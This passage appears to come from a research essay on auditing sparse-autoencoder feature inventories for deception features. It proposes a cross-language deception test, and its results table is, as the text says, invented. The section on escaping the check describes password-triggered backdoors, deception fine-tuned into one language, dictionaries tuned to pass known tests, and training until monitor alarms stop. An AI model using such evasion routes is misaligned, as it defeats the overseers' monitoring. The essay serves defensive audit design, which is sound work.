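Both SAEs lost some information about harmful intent. With the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on new prompts of the familiar kind. An auditor who tested only familiar prompts would have missed most of it.

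Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match SAEs at several tasks, such as finding accidental patterns in a dataset. They added in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues more broadly that interpretability cannot be relied on to detect deception. Some researchers think only interpretability can make safety checks highly reliable, because a deceptive model could tell auditors whatever they want to hear, but its internal activity would probably be harder to fake. Nanda used to agree, but now thinks interpretability has problems as deep as those of judging a model by what it says. Current tools miss features, and researchers have no correct answers to check them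 against. A capable model might also learn to hide its computations from these tools. The main problem is that auditors would have to prove a negative, and nobody knows whether ruling out deception requires understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. Nanda still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several, and is more hopeful about using it to show that a model is misaligned.

One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another agreed in principle, but said that existing explanations cover perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Nanda added that an SAE's reconstruction could carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its latents, or in latents that do not mean what researchers think, so running only the "understood" part would not guarantee that the dangerous part was gone.

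Marks objected to treating the Google DeepMind experiment as a test of completeness. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. Nanda replied that the team had also considered several other failures, and that the gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

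Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), offer a way to reconcile the results by arguing that SAEs may be weaker tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This supports using SAEs in audits to suggest what to investigate, but not to claim completeness, because a tool can find many unknown concepts and still miss others.

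### Symmetries that safety features might have

Symmetry checks could make some completeness claims testable. The table lists four changes to a text that might produce predictable families of safety-relevant features.

| Change | Example | What to expect from a good inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the text | A lie in English, then in Hindi | A response in every language |
| Swap user and assistant | The user misleads the assistant, or the reverse | A response to both, and a way to tell them apart |
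| Swap self and other | "I hid the file", "She hid the file" | A response to both, and a way to tell them apart |
| Swap true and false | A statement and its denial | A way to tell them apart |

Templeton and colleagues found many latents that respond to the same concept in several languages. Translating the text doesn't change such a latent's response, so it has no separate partners in other languages. But Olah mentions neurons that respond to a particular word in one language, and these would have a separate partner in each other language. An auditor should therefore check that, in every language, at least one latent in the inventory responds to the concept, and not expect a fixed number of latents.

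Training treats the user and assistant roles differently, so a network may not represent them symmetrically. The dictionary may also cover only one role. Google DeepMind originally trained its SAEs for the chat version of Gemma on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without replies from the model. Smith and colleagues found that further training on real conversations helped single latents detect harmful intent. A dictionary trained without replies could cover deception by users but miss deception by the assistant.

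If a latent responds equally to the model's own deception and to a fictional character's, an auditor cannot tell from it which one is happening. Anthropic had to filter out transcripts in which a latent was active only because Mythos Preview was reading about a concept or writing fiction. Marks gives a harder case, in which one model tells people what it thinks is correct and another tells them what they already believe. They give the same answer whenever the person is right, so data that separates them may be hard to collect.

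One latent may cover both true and false if one is much more common than the other, as with mild and severe pain. An auditor also has to distinguish what is true from what a character believes and from what the model treats as true.

### A proposed test for deception across languages

The following proposed test does not seem to have been used in any published audit. The expected family is the concept of deception in ten languages, including some that are rare in the training data. The auditor checks whether the dictionary preserves the concept in every language in which the network represents it.

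1. **Fix the plan.** Choose the model version, layer, dictionary, languages and pass conditions before seeing any results. List the latents that the inventory labels as related to deception.
2. **Write the scenarios.** For example, Anna tells a customer whether a shop is open. Vary whether it is open, whether she believes it is open and what she says, which gives eight versions. She is trying to deceive in the four versions where her words contradict her belief. The truth, her belief and her words are each balanced between the deceptive and honest versions, so none of them alone reveals deception.
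3. **Add controls.** Include contradictions without deception, such as an actor reading a line that she knows is untrue. Otherwise the test might only detect contradiction.
4. **Translate.** Ask fluent speakers to translate 200 such scenarios and check that the meaning survives.
5. **Test the network.** Use half of the scenarios in nine languages to find a direction u that separates deceptive from honest versions. Test it on the other half in the tenth language, and repeat this for every language. If it fails, train a probe within that language, since the network may use a different direction there.
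6. **Test the dictionary.** Measure how much of the difference the reconstruction loses and how much the labelled latents carry.

The share that the dictionary misses is r, the measure from the earlier check of the reconstruction error, with u as the predicted direction. The share that the labelled latents carry is

q = Σ Δzᵢ(u·dᵢ) / (u·Δx)

where Δx is the average difference in activity between the deceptive and honest versions in one language, the sum runs over the labelled latents, Δzᵢ is the average change in a latent's strength, and dᵢ is its direction. An audit needs both measures. A dictionary can preserve deception in latents with unrelated labels, in which case the information is present but a monitor that watches the labelled latents will miss it.

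A reasonable pass condition would be r below 0.2 and q above 0.5 in every language where the probe scores at least 0.9. These thresholds are partly arbitrary. To check that the test can detect a gap, the auditor should create one by switching off the relevant latents in one language. The results below are invented.

| Language | Probe score | Difference in activity | Difference in reconstruction | r | q | Result |
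|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Hindi | 0.97 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Labels miss it |
| Swahili | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.10 | Possible gap |
| Welsh | 0.52 | 0.1 | – | – | – | Cannot tell |

For Swahili, the auditor would next work through the six steps for investigating a gap. The Welsh result counts as neither a pass nor a gap, because the network may not represent deception at this layer or the probe may have failed to find it.

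This test covers deception that the model reads about. To test for deception by the model itself, the auditor would need examples of the model deceiving someone, which are much harder to obtain and label.

### What gaps and passes can establish

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) sets out the logic of claims that something bad never happens, such as "the sandbox is never escaped", where a sandbox is an isolated environment for running a program. One escape refutes the claim, but no list of passed tests proves it, because the claim covers every input and runs of any length.

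The claim that an inventory contains every feature has the same form, so one confirmed missing feature refutes it. But a missing feature is harder to confirm than an escape, because the evidence comes from imperfect probes.

Passed tests can establish more when the family is small enough to test in full. If an auditor uses reliable tests on all ten languages that a company supports, the results support a claim about deception in those languages. They provide little evidence about an eleventh language, and even less about bioweapons or power-seeking.

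*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) suggests a way to report incomplete coverage in safety tests for AI agents that use software tools. The method turns each existing test into a safety rule, applies the rules to newly generated dangerous situations, and counts those that remain dangerous as uncovered. The number of possible situations is unlimited, so the paper does not claim absolute completeness and instead plots how the share of uncovered cases grows as the search continues. An interpretability auditor could similarly plot the number of confirmed gaps against the number of families tested. A curve that levels off would be encouraging, but it might only mean that the auditor had run out of new kinds of family to test.

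### How a dangerous feature could escape the check

If someone fine-tuned a model to deceive users only in Swahili, the new feature would have no partners in other languages, so the symmetry would not predict it. Passing the test before the fine-tuning would provide no evidence about the new model. The dictionary could also be out of date. Anthropic trained its SAE on one version of Mythos Preview and ran its analyses on various early versions, which it warned might not fully represent the final model. Auditors should therefore repeat the check on the version that the company will release. They could also compare it with the earlier version and investigate any response that changed in only one language.

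Someone could train a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a secret password. The password belongs to no natural family, so symmetry gives no reason to look for it. The SAE is also likely to miss it if the password never appears in the SAE's training data. An audit could find every expected member of many families and still miss this backdoor. Auditors have to look for it in other ways, such as inspecting the model's training data and testing its behaviour.

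A developer who knows which families an auditor will check can train the dictionary on them, and the dictionary may then pass without being more complete elsewhere. Balogh guarded against this by also testing SAEs on kinds of change not used in training. An auditor could go further by choosing the families at random after the developer has fixed the dictionary, and keeping some secret for later audits. A full set of directions from an equivariant SAE should not count as a pass, since the method generates complete families by design.

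A developer could also train the model until the alarms stop, but this might hide the activity without changing the model's behaviour. Anthropic says it never used SAE latent activations or probe scores directly as a training signal, although it sometimes fixed training problems that they revealed.

### Wording that an auditor could defend

An auditor should name what the test covered and avoid turning a failure to find something into a claim that it does not exist.

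| Result | Defensible claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed gap | "The dictionary is incomplete: it misses deception in Swahili." | "The model is dangerous." |
| Every tested language passes | "We found no gap for deception in these ten languages." | "The dictionary contains every deception feature." |
| The probe finds nothing in Welsh | "We could not tell whether this layer represents deception in Welsh." | "The model cannot deceive people in Welsh." |
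| No alarm during monitoring | "No monitored latent passed its threshold on these transcripts." | "The model did not deceive anyone." |

Companies also have to judge a model's overall risk, which needs more evidence than a feature inventory can provide. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk as "Very low, but higher than for previous models". It based its assessment on several safeguards, including tests of behaviour and security controls, and said that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. A statement about the inventory could be one part of such a report. For an imaginary audit in which eight of ten languages passed, it might read:

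> We tested whether the dictionary for layer 20 of the release version preserves the concept of deception in ten languages, which we chose after the developer had finalized the dictionary. The layer distinguished deceptive from honest speakers in nine languages, and the dictionary met our conditions in eight of them. It failed in Swahili, and further tests confirmed the gap, so the dictionary is incomplete. We could not reach a conclusion about Welsh. We did not test other layers, deception by the model itself, or features outside this family, and our results do not show how many other features the dictionary lacks.
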